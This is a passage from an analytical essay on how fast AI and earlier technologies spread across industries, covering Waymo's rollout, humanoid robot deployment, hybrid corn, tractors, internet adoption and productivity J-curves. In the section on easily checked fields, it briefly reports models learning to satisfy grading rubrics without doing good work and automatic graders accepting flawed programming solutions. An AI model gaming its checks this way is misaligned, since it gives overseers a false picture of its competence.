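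San Diego also had to wait for a permit. One California agency licenses the cars and another licenses the taxi service. The taxi regulator let Waymo carry passengers in San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026), and rides in San Diego began about two weeks later. Elsewhere the wait has no end in sight. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reported in June that the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions had kept the company out of the city. Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services after a union representing 70,000 app drivers objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Toronto is waiting for facilities and staff as well, and Waymo hopes to carry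 its first riders there in 2028.

### Where the cars may drive

A robotaxi service can open in a city without driving on all of its roads. Before November, Waymo carried passengers on freeways in only five areas: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating without drivers on freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

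The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all five areas. It had already paused freeway rides that May, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the same fault. Shared software narrowed the differences between cities here by removing a capability from all of them at once. If regulators accept the correction, it should also reach all of them at once.

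Weather also limits self-driving cars. Waymo reported in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still preparing them for snow. On 18 November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later it stopped service across the Bay Area ahead of storms and the year's highest tides, ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so demand for human taxi drivers may also have been low.

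By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had in the same five cities. California restricted the cars because of one recurring hazard, which can endanger people working in construction zones even if the cars are safer on average.

### Updating cars that people already own

Carmakers can also send driving software to cars they sold years ago through over-the-air updates, which the car downloads over its own internet connection. In October 2015 Tesla used one to switch on Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance on highways while the driver watches. Cars built since the previous autumn already had the necessary camera and radar, so they gained the feature without visiting a garage. Older Teslas lacked those sensors, so the update couldn't give them Autopilot. Updates can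 also correct faults quickly. When Tesla recalled about two million American cars in December 2023 over how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention, it sent the fix as a download.

This is much faster than Waymo's rollout. Tesla doesn't have to buy a fleet or rent a depot in each city, because its customers already own cars there. But a driver who has to keep watching the road saves effort and not much time, and removing the driver may require new hardware. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that cars with the computer it began fitting in 2019 would need a new one before they could drive themselves unsupervised. Tesla would have to install the new computer in each car.

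Most cars can't receive such an update. The average car or light truck on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to the data company S&P Global Mobility, so it dated from about 2012, two years before Tesla started fitting the hardware for Autopilot. There are roughly 290 million vehicles on the road and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take around 18 years even if every car sold from tomorrow could drive itself. Capital turnover therefore matters about as much for private cars as it did for factory machinery.

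Robotaxis avoid some of that wait because passengers share them, much as customers share the chips in a data centre. Herger reports 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area, which is nearly 40 a day for each of 1,200 cars. If a private car makes three trips a day, one robotaxi can make as many trips as about thirteen private cars. People can also use robotaxis without giving up their own cars. However, the rule that kept old looms running applies to cars too. Owners will compare the fare only with the cost of fuel and upkeep, so many will keep driving until their cars wear out.

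Waymo plans to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it has borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If each robotaxi did the work of thirteen private cars, 20,000 would do the work of 260,000, which is less than a thousandth of the American total. If the fleet kept growing fivefold every 14 months, it would take about five more years to do the work of the rest. In the last of those years, Waymo would need as many new cars as all American buyers now buy in a year, so the growth would almost certainly slow before then.

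### How many robots are working?

Humanoid robots have arms and a roughly human shape, and their makers intend them to do many kinds of job. Production is growing even faster than Waymo's fleet. Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reports a Counterpoint Research count of over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000 in nine months. The largest maker, the Chinese company AgiBot, built six prototypes in 2023 and delivered its 20,000th robot on 24 September 2026 (Le Fil Robotique, 2026, *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot*).

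Far fewer humanoid robots do useful work than are shipped. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment. AgiBot's 20,000th robot went to a Chinese theme park where more than 300 of its machines started work on the same day, and Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Robots that amuse visitors may well make money for their owners, but their sales are weak evidence that they can do jobs such as stacking shelves.

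Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) examines the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American company that listed on the stock market in November and has one of the longest commercial records in the business. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Nine sites had committed to its robots, but the flagship customer had three of them. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, due to ship in 2027. The buyer has ties to the company, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer would be.

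The jobs that humanoid robots do repeatedly are narrow, such as moving plastic crates in a warehouse. In a trial that ended in 2025, robots made by Figure spent months loading sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure says they loaded over 90,000 parts.

Reliability matters a great deal in work like this. A robot that moves one crate every thirty seconds makes 960 moves in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, someone has to help it about ten times a shift, and at 99.9 percent, about once. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December that the company RoboForce had reached 99.9 percent. But success rates depend heavily on the task, and a robot that handles identical crates reliably may be much less reliable in a kitchen.

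### Is the missing part software?

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that robotics is "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". His evidence is that people can learn, with very little training, to operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them. A remote operator has only the robot's cameras, joints and grip to work with, so if the robot can clear a table under a person's control, its body is good enough for that task and it lacks a controller as good as the person. Patel thinks an AI that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Without one, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

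The argument is persuasive for the tasks that operators have already done. It is weaker on speed and durability, since an operator who can't feel what the robot is holding may work slowly, and motors wear out whoever is in control. It also covers only what one robot could do, and the number of robots is a separate limit.

Even with perfect software, the number of robots would limit how much physical work AI could do. Adding Zhou's estimate for 2025 to Counterpoint's count for 2026 gives about 58,000 humanoid robots. If each worked 140 hours a week, it could do the work of three and a half people on 40-hour weeks, so together they could do about 200,000 jobs. Based on Dingel and Neiman's shares, the United States alone has around 100 million jobs that people can't do from home. Doing all of them would take about 29 million robots working the same hours.

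Makers are on course to ship about 55,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If output quadrupled every year from there, they would have built a total of 29 million during 2031. If it only doubled, they would reach that total at the start of 2035. Both dates are optimistic because they assume that no robot breaks down for good and that every one goes to the United States. Perfect software would bring in orders and money for new factories, but the factories and the robots' motors and gearboxes would still take time to build. While robots were scarce, they would go first to the fields that could pay most for them, and the last field might get them several years after the first.

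A shortage of robots also slows improvements to the software. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the case for slow change made by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about twenty years, because each stage had to be proven on real roads. Simulation can replace part of this kind of practice, but the rest, such as folding real towels, can't be sped up. A thousand robots can collect as much experience in an hour as one robot collects in six weeks, so a company with more machines can improve its software faster. Patel's ideal learner would need much less practice, so the argument depends heavily on such a learner arriving.

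Software can have the largest and fastest effect where machines are already in place. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Amazon has over a million robots in its warehouses, and in July 2025 it introduced an AI model to direct their movements, which it expected to cut their travel time by 10 percent. Where travel time limits the work, that would be like adding about 100,000 robots. But a newer and much larger Amazon model, with 62 billion parameters, was running on only 500 robots in December 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

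The possible gain from better software depends on how much of a machine's ability goes unused. A factory arm that stands idle 40 percent of the time can do at most two-thirds more work at its present speed. Many of these arms are bolted to the floor behind a fence and have no cameras. Owners can sometimes add a camera or a better gripper, as Waymo adds sensors to other companies' cars. If the job requires the arm to move around the building or work safely beside people, they will usually have to buy a different robot, and under Salter's rule they have little reason to do so while the old one still earns more than it costs to run.

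## Does each field still need its own version of the technology?

Equipment is little help until someone makes a version that suits the work. Toolmakers had to redesign the lathe before motors were much use to a machine shop. American farmers also had to wait for versions of hybrid corn and the tractor that suited their work, and economists have measured both delays unusually well.

### Corn for Iowa and corn for Georgia

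To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for at least four years and keep only the best lines. These inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated ones restores their vigour, and the best crosses yield 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, called the breakthrough the "invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area. A cross that thrives in Iowa may fail in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different.

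Griliches treated hybrid seed as commercially available in a state once farmers had planted it on 10 percent of the land it would eventually occupy. Iowa reached that point around 1936 and Georgia in 1948. Iowa's farmers went from planting hybrids on 6 percent of their corn land in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, and Georgia's took about twice as long to make the same change. In his fitted curves, Georgia reached half of its eventual adoption about fourteen and a half years after Iowa did, and the late arrival of suitable seed accounts for about twelve of those years. That estimate depends on using the 10 percent mark as a sign of availability. But Griliches also checked when hybrids first clearly outperformed ordinary corn in official trials, and those dates put the areas in almost the same order.

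Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that seed companies generally entered areas with dense corn planting first, because they expected the most profit there. They could reuse some of their work at the same latitude, where growing seasons are similar in length, so hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south. Public research stations changed the order a little, because those in Wisconsin and Minnesota started early, while most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

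### A tractor for wheat, then one for everything

The Fordson tractor, which Ford introduced in 1917, could pull a plough or a grain combine, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn without destroying it. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 estimate that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in common grains but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn. The remaining work on corn took four to six horses, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. Corn farmers who bought a tractor could therefore sell hardly any of their horses.

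International Harvester was working on a more versatile tractor by 1919. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and it survived only on money the company's president had set aside. The resulting Farmall went on sale in 1925. It sat high off the ground and had adjustable wheels, so the same tractor could plough, cultivate and harvest. Competitors copied it, and general-purpose models made up over 85 percent of the tractors the four main manufacturers built from 1933 to 1940.

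Gross found the change in county records. In Midwestern counties with 10 percentage points more of their farmland in wheat, tractor ownership grew by about 4 points more between 1925 and 1930, while the share in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The result held when Gross controlled for farm size, dealers, government relief and the spread of hybrid corn. Gross estimates that the Midwest would have had about a quarter more tractors in 1930 if they had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country.

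Each region had to wait for its own hybrid, however many breeders had already made for other places, but one better tractor served wheat, corn and cotton.

### A vision system for each task

Until recently, AI had to be adapted to each task, much as hybrid corn had to be bred for each region. A factory that wanted a camera to spot cracked tiles had to collect pictures of its tiles and pay people to mark the cracks. Engineers then trained a neural network on the pictures, usually starting from one already trained on general photographs, a process called fine-tuning. The finished system could not read an x-ray, and it might need retraining when the factory changed its glaze.

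Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out how often such a project would pay. They went through a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks and found 414 in private business that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products or reading medical images. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace a worker. They then estimated the cost of building that system and running it for five years, and compared it with the wages each firm would save.

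The engineering cost $1.765 million upfront and then about $243,000 a year, not including data and computing. One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. By the study's accounting, a bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering alone.

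Most firms are too small to justify automating most tasks. Svanberg and colleagues found that the tasks worth automating made up only 23 percent of the pay for vision work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, attributes this to the "last mile" cost of customising a general system for each use. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, the share worth automating rose to 49 percent. If a single system could do each task for the whole economy, it rose to 88 percent.

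The engineering cost estimate is the weakest part of the study because it comes from one earlier project, which was about forecasting. But even when the researchers lowered that estimate by four-fifths, the share reached no more than a third. The conclusion that single firms could rarely afford their own systems looks sound for the technology they studied.

### What has changed since 2024

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026), by several of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. With a separate system for each firm, only 10.8 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. That rose to 96.7 percent when all the firms in an industry group shared a system, and to 99.6 percent when the whole economy shared one. The two studies model costs differently, so the fall from 23 to 10.8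 percent doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. In both studies, tailoring is too expensive mainly when each firm has to pay for it alone.

In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would soon share AI systems. They expected each task to need a separate service, whose sellers would have to win over firms one by one and persuade them to hand over private data. General models have removed much of that difficulty. A tile maker, for example, doesn't have to join a tile-inspection platform, because the model it already uses for letters also accepts photographs.

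The bakery could try the same thing. If a model cost a cent per picture, 200 pictures a day would cost $730 a year, well below the $14,000 in wages. Somebody would first have to test whether the model could tell good flour from bad. Taking the pictures might also be nearly as much trouble as looking at the flour, so the bakery might reasonably not bother, but the price of a training project would no longer be the reason.

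### How one model serves many fields

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Training on contracts, medical papers, repair manuals and computer code adjusts one shared set of parameters. Much of what helps the model predict one kind of text, such as grammar, arithmetic or the structure of an argument, also helps with the others. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions.

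A user can then describe the task in ordinary language. A lawyer can ask the model to list the lease clauses that let the landlord raise the rent, and a nurse can ask it to list the drugs in a referral letter. Neither has to collect examples or train a model. A corn breeder needed at least four years to make an inbred line, while writing clear instructions for a model may take an afternoon.

The request can also include documents, such as a firm's price list. The model calculates each new token from everything in its context, which is the text and images it can take into account at once, so the price list can change the answer. By early 2026, some models had contexts of a million tokens, enough for several long books. Including a document doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next request has to include it again.

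In one of Svanberg and colleagues' case studies, a maker of industrial parts wanted to identify broken ones from customers' photographs. The researchers thought it unlikely that the developer of a general model would ever have enough data to recognise every firm's products. That may well be right, but the manufacturer can now give a general model pages from its own catalogue along with the photograph. With thousands of similar parts, it would need software to pick out the likely pages first, and it would have to check how often the model mistook one part for another.

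### Developers still buy training field by field

Developers pay a great deal for narrower training, which they would have little reason to do if broad training were enough. Much of the money goes on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that scored well. In November 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu reported that suppliers now sell developers the tasks, simulated workplaces for practising them, and the checkers.

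A checker can run a program to see whether it works. No such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis, so AI developers pay professionals to write one. In October, the Chinese news site Ifeng described a copywriter who had lost work to AI and joined several hundred people writing sample user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each set took hours. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

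The copywriter's employer was Mercor, an American company that says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and about 91 percent of it came from developers of general models, according to a report in The Information cited by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for agents (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

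Some of this training is very narrow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites the supplier Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed concludes that developers are improving their models one patch at a time.

Still, developers pay for each patch once, while the firms in Svanberg and colleagues' study each had to pay for their own system. If a developer spent $50 million training a model for legal work and a million lawyers used it, the cost would be $50 a lawyer. A developer choosing which field to train for next is much like a seed company choosing between Iowa and Georgia. It has good reason to start where customers are numerous and well paid, so fields with fewer or lower-paid customers will wait longer.

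### The macrophage and the general skill

The podcaster Patel doubts that developers could ever finish the list. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* recounts a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (an immune cell that swallows germs and debris) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it.

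Patel thought that reply missed the difficulty. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the same biologist has many other small tasks, some of which change from day to day. A training project for each would cost far more than it saved. A new human assistant needs no such project, because people can learn from a few corrections. The argument resembles Svanberg and colleagues' bakery example, except that the task here is so local that sharing a system with other firms may not help. Patel accepted that training a model once to use common tools, such as a web browser, makes sense. But he thought that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace, and that AI had no reliable way to learn them.

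Early in 2026 Patel asked Anthropic's Amodei why companies build environments to teach models particular programs if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, meaning to do well on tasks it has never practised, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although nobody had trained it to do that. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as it expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

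He also said that models are very good at learning within a long context, which is more relevant to the macrophage example. The biologist could give the model thirty labelled pictures from the laboratory's own slides and a note on how to tell the cells apart. If that worked, tailoring the model would take an hour and require no training. But the model would not remember the biologist's later corrections unless someone added them to the note. Patel's complaint would then apply more to the hundredth slide than to the first, because a human assistant would have improved by then without anyone writing the corrections down.

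Reed finds Amodei's comparison weak. He argues that if training on some tasks reliably improved performance on unrelated ones, companies would have demonstrated it by now. He adds that models have little to practise on for most kinds of work, because the internet has plenty of advice about, for example, negotiating a deal, but few records of people doing it.

The spending doesn't settle the dispute, because a developer would buy tasks from many fields whether it hoped to cover them all or to generalise from them. The growth rates slightly support Amodei's view. Mercor's revenue rose by 70 percent in a year when Anthropic's grew several times over, so the use of models seems to be growing faster than spending on this kind of training. But Mercor is only one supplier, and developers do some of the work themselves. A better test would compare a model's progress in fields where its developer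 had bought training with its progress in fields where it hadn't. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to allow this.

### Who does the tailoring now?

For most work with text, customers no longer have to train their own models. A law firm can summarise a contract without a legal model, just as a farmer with a Farmall could grow wheat without a separate tractor. The developer now handles training for skills common to a whole profession, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. It pays experts to teach the AI these skills and spreads the cost over every customer.

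Each firm still has to supply its own local knowledge. Someone there has to write the instructions, choose the documents, test the answers and connect the model to the firm's systems. Much of this is the same co-invention that earlier technologies required, but trying an idea is far cheaper when it means rewriting a paragraph instead of rebuilding a machine. Physical work and unusual kinds of data may still need their own models.

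In *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Washington Examiner, July 2026), the policy analyst Will Rinehart wrote that AI was in its "Wheat Belt stage." He mostly blames the delay on companies that have not cleaned up their data or rearranged their work, whereas Gross's corn farmers were waiting for a tractor that could do the job. This difference affects how quickly AI spreads, because a better model reaches every customer at once, but each company has to rearrange its own work.

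### Do easily checked fields still go first?

Fields where work is cheap to check have a large advantage in reinforcement learning. A computer can test a program for a fraction of a cent. A lawyer on $400 an hour who spends 15 minutes grading a memo costs $100, so grading 10,000 attempts would cost $1 million. Written standards reduce that cost. If the lawyer instead spends five hours describing a good memo, the developer pays $2,000, and a second model can grade any number of attempts against the description.

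The first model may then learn to satisfy the description without writing a good memo. Software has this problem too. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using one version of the test after finding serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined.

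Mathematics and programming have nevertheless led, and in mid-2026 Patel still described mathematics as the area where AI was progressing fastest. Ease of checking probably explains only part of programming's lead. Reed points out that programmers work in text and have published vast amounts of it, so a model can learn from the work itself, while a book about running for president is a poor record of a campaign. Lawyers also leave a great deal of their work in writing, but a good argument is much harder to check than a program, and nursing is neither well recorded in text nor easy to check.

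Developers also have fewer tests for some fields than for others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts occupations with at least one task covered by five or more questions in public AI tests. They include 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and its count leaves out developers' private tests and any that models have already mastered. Even so, the imbalance is large, and developers have a harder time improving skills they can't measure.

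Amodei told Patel that he already saw substantial generalisation from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He was nearly certain this would continue, with a little doubt about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If he is right, AI will still reach fields in the same order, but the gaps between them will shrink. Gaps may also open up within professions instead of between them. Doctors, for example, both calculate drug doses and plan treatment. A model can be trained on dose calculations with known answers, but it may take years to find out whether a treatment plan was wise.

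## Do people and organisations still have to change how they work?

An insurer might take twenty days to settle a claim that its staff work on for only three hours. The rest of the time, the claim waits for an assessor, a manager's approval or the next payment run. If AI lets staff do two hours of reading and writing in ten minutes, the customer still waits about twenty days. To pay claims in two days, the insurer would have to change who may approve them. That means rewriting job descriptions, retraining staff and deciding who is responsible for a bad payment.

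Manufacturers had much the same experience when they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. But they also needed new buildings, so it's hard to tell how long reorganisation alone would have delayed them. Business software is a better test because it needs much less new equipment.

### Email in almost every workplace

By the end of 2000, 88.6 percent of American commercial workplaces with over 100 employees had basic internet access, enough for email and browsing, but only 12.6 percent were using the internet to change their operations. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002), in *Digital Dispersion*, calculated both figures from a commercial survey of 86,879 workplaces, weighted to match the national mix of industries. To count towards the second figure, a workplace had to have committed to at least two substantial projects, such as moving its purchasing or customer service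 onto the internet. Including workplaces that had only begun to experiment raised the share to 23.2 percent.

Basic internet access was fairly even across industries, reaching at least 90 percent in all but four broad industries and about 80 percent even among retailers. Operational use ranged from 27.9 percent in the management of companies, which is mostly corporate headquarters and holding companies, to 4.7 percent in local passenger transport. Forman and colleagues also found that most of the leading industries, such as banking, insurance and electronics, had led in computing two decades earlier. Wholesale trade was an exception, because wholesalers had made little use of computers but the internet helped them coordinate deliveries.

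A bus company may have had less to gain than a bank, so some of the gap between industries may not be delay. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, complain that economists have studied the costs of co-invention closely and neglected the benefits, which differ from one technology to the next. Both affected internet adoption. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2004), in *City or Country*, compared workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Rural workplaces were slightly more likely than urban ones to have basic access, probably because cheap communication is worth more to a remote business. Urban workplaces were about one percentage point more likely to use the internet in their operations, which often requires outside specialists who are easier to find in cities.

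The internet is a close precedent for AI, because it too became available to nearly every field at about the same time and ran on computers that many firms already had. Although access spread evenly, some industries were slower to use it in their operations. The survey was taken when most firms had been online for only a few years, so it doesn't show how long the slower industries eventually took.

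### The slow death of the mainframe

The earlier move from mainframes to client/server computing in business gives a better idea of the time involved. Large organisations used to run payroll, reservations and accounts on mainframes, powerful central computers that only specialists could program. A manager who asked which salespeople were behind a fall in sales might wait a long time for the computing department to find out. In the late 1980s suppliers began to offer client/server computing, in which desktop computers (the clients) handle the screens and simple analysis, while shared machines (the servers) keep the data.

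Engineers expected companies to switch from mainframes to servers fairly quickly. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) tracked the switch from the first trial of the new system to the removal of the last mainframe, using surveys that covered more than half of America's large computing users. Corporate data centres bought servers rapidly, but at first they also kept adding mainframe capacity, though more slowly than before.

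Bresnahan and Greenstein found that organisations were slow to switch when their applications were complex or unlike anybody else's. An airline's reservation system, for example, contains the airline's own rules about who may change a ticket and at what price, and ready-made software couldn't supply those. The evidence didn't support two popular explanations, that suppliers such as IBM had locked their customers in and that computing departments were obstructing the change. Cheaper machines could not have made the switch cheap, because hardware had historically taken up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget.

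Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, estimated these costs. Buyers of information technology spend roughly three to ten times as much as sellers on technical invention, mainly on writing and maintaining their own software. They spend three to ten times as much as sellers' and buyers' technical work combined on working out new business uses and changing the organisation to suit them. For every dollar that sellers spend on inventing, buyers therefore spend between about $15 and $120. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even at the low end the supplier bears only a small part of the total cost.

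The first organisations to leave their mainframes were those that could change most easily, often for less valuable applications, rather than those with the most to gain. Bresnahan describes a typical cycle in which early adopters struggle for about five years before the technology pays off, and later adopters then take perhaps another five to copy them. Anyone could buy a server in 1990, so slow delivery did not cause most of the later adopters' extra delay.

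### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganisation also makes a new technology look worse at first than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year, or $100,000 each, and ten of them are assigned to redesign how it handles orders. The other ninety produce $9 million, so measured output per worker falls to $90,000. If the ten had built a machine worth $1 million, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they rarely count a new routine. When the routine is ready, all 100 return to ordinary work and produce $12 million a year, or $120,000 each. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. The later figures slightly overstate the firm's productivity because they leave out the routine as an input, just as the earlier ones left it out as an output.

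If half of a country's fields are in the dip while the other half have come out of it, their effects can cancel out in the national figures. Flat national productivity is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening in any particular field.

Not every organisation reaches the upward part of the curve. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on American hospitals that installed electronic medical records. Costs fell after several years at hospitals in cities with plenty of health-technology workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had gained little benefit.

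In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated the J-curve for computers by comparing American industries. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years and no statistically significant gain until after the eighth. The gain peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in the twelfth year. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's in 1981, AI's gains would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

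Peng gives three reasons for the lag in computing, and two of them apply less to AI. Components such as chips and telecom equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, whereas customers can now rent a share of a data centre for cents. Many uses of computers, above all the internet, were worth little until enough other people had joined, but a model is useful to a lawyer even if no other lawyer has one. Peng considers the third reason, the need to reorganise work, the most important. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data and new ways of working, and spending on reorganisation didn't grow quickly until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that spent most on redesigning work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

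Peng thinks firms are reorganising more slowly this time, while hardware spending grows faster. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on intangibles such as reorganisation in 2026. In March, Fortune (2026) put the year's expected capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $667 billion. At $1.70 of intangible spending per dollar of capital spending, firms would need to spend $1.1 trillion on intangibles. This comparison overstates the gap, because the data centres serve customers worldwide and many of the chips are for training future models. Still, a fourfold gap is large enough to suggest that most of the reorganisation is still to come.

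Economists disagree about whether the upturn has already begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued in February 2026 that American productivity growth had nearly doubled in 2025 and that the country was entering a "harvest phase". Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, countered that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so one good year can't settle the question. In the analysis that Fortune covered in March, Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30 percent in two areas, one of them software, but no meaningful effect on the economy as a whole. That is roughly what staggered adoption would look like in its early years.

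### The case for human speed

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor set out their case for slow change in a 2025 essay called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is hardly a low estimate. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages:

1. Researchers find a new method or capability, such as the large language model.
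2. Companies build products on it, such as a programming tool.
3. Early users find out what the products are good for and how to avoid their mistakes.
4. Whole organisations and industries adapt, changing their structure, their rules and sometimes the law.

In his lecture slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives individuals creating simple apps with AI as an example of the third stage. He told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the last stage takes longest. The essay's explanation is that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted by the blogger Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

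In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) respond to people who point to AI's rapid spread by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Most American doctors told a medical association that they used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

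They also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of the work. Earlier technologies have already sped up whatever was easy to speed up, so the remaining bottlenecks tend to be steps that software can't speed up, such as a legally required approval. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the consequences of failing to modernise.

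Narayanan and Kapoor think instant delivery "probably made diffusion slightly faster" but makes adoption feel dramatically faster. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections faster. Now everybody has to decide about each new AI capability as soon as it appears.

One of their own examples suggests that "slightly" may be too low. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use of those models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for itself when to think. Users hadn't learned anything new, but OpenAI had removed the step of choosing a model for everyone at once. A change like this can work for habits that depend on a product's design, though it won't reorganise an insurer's approvals.

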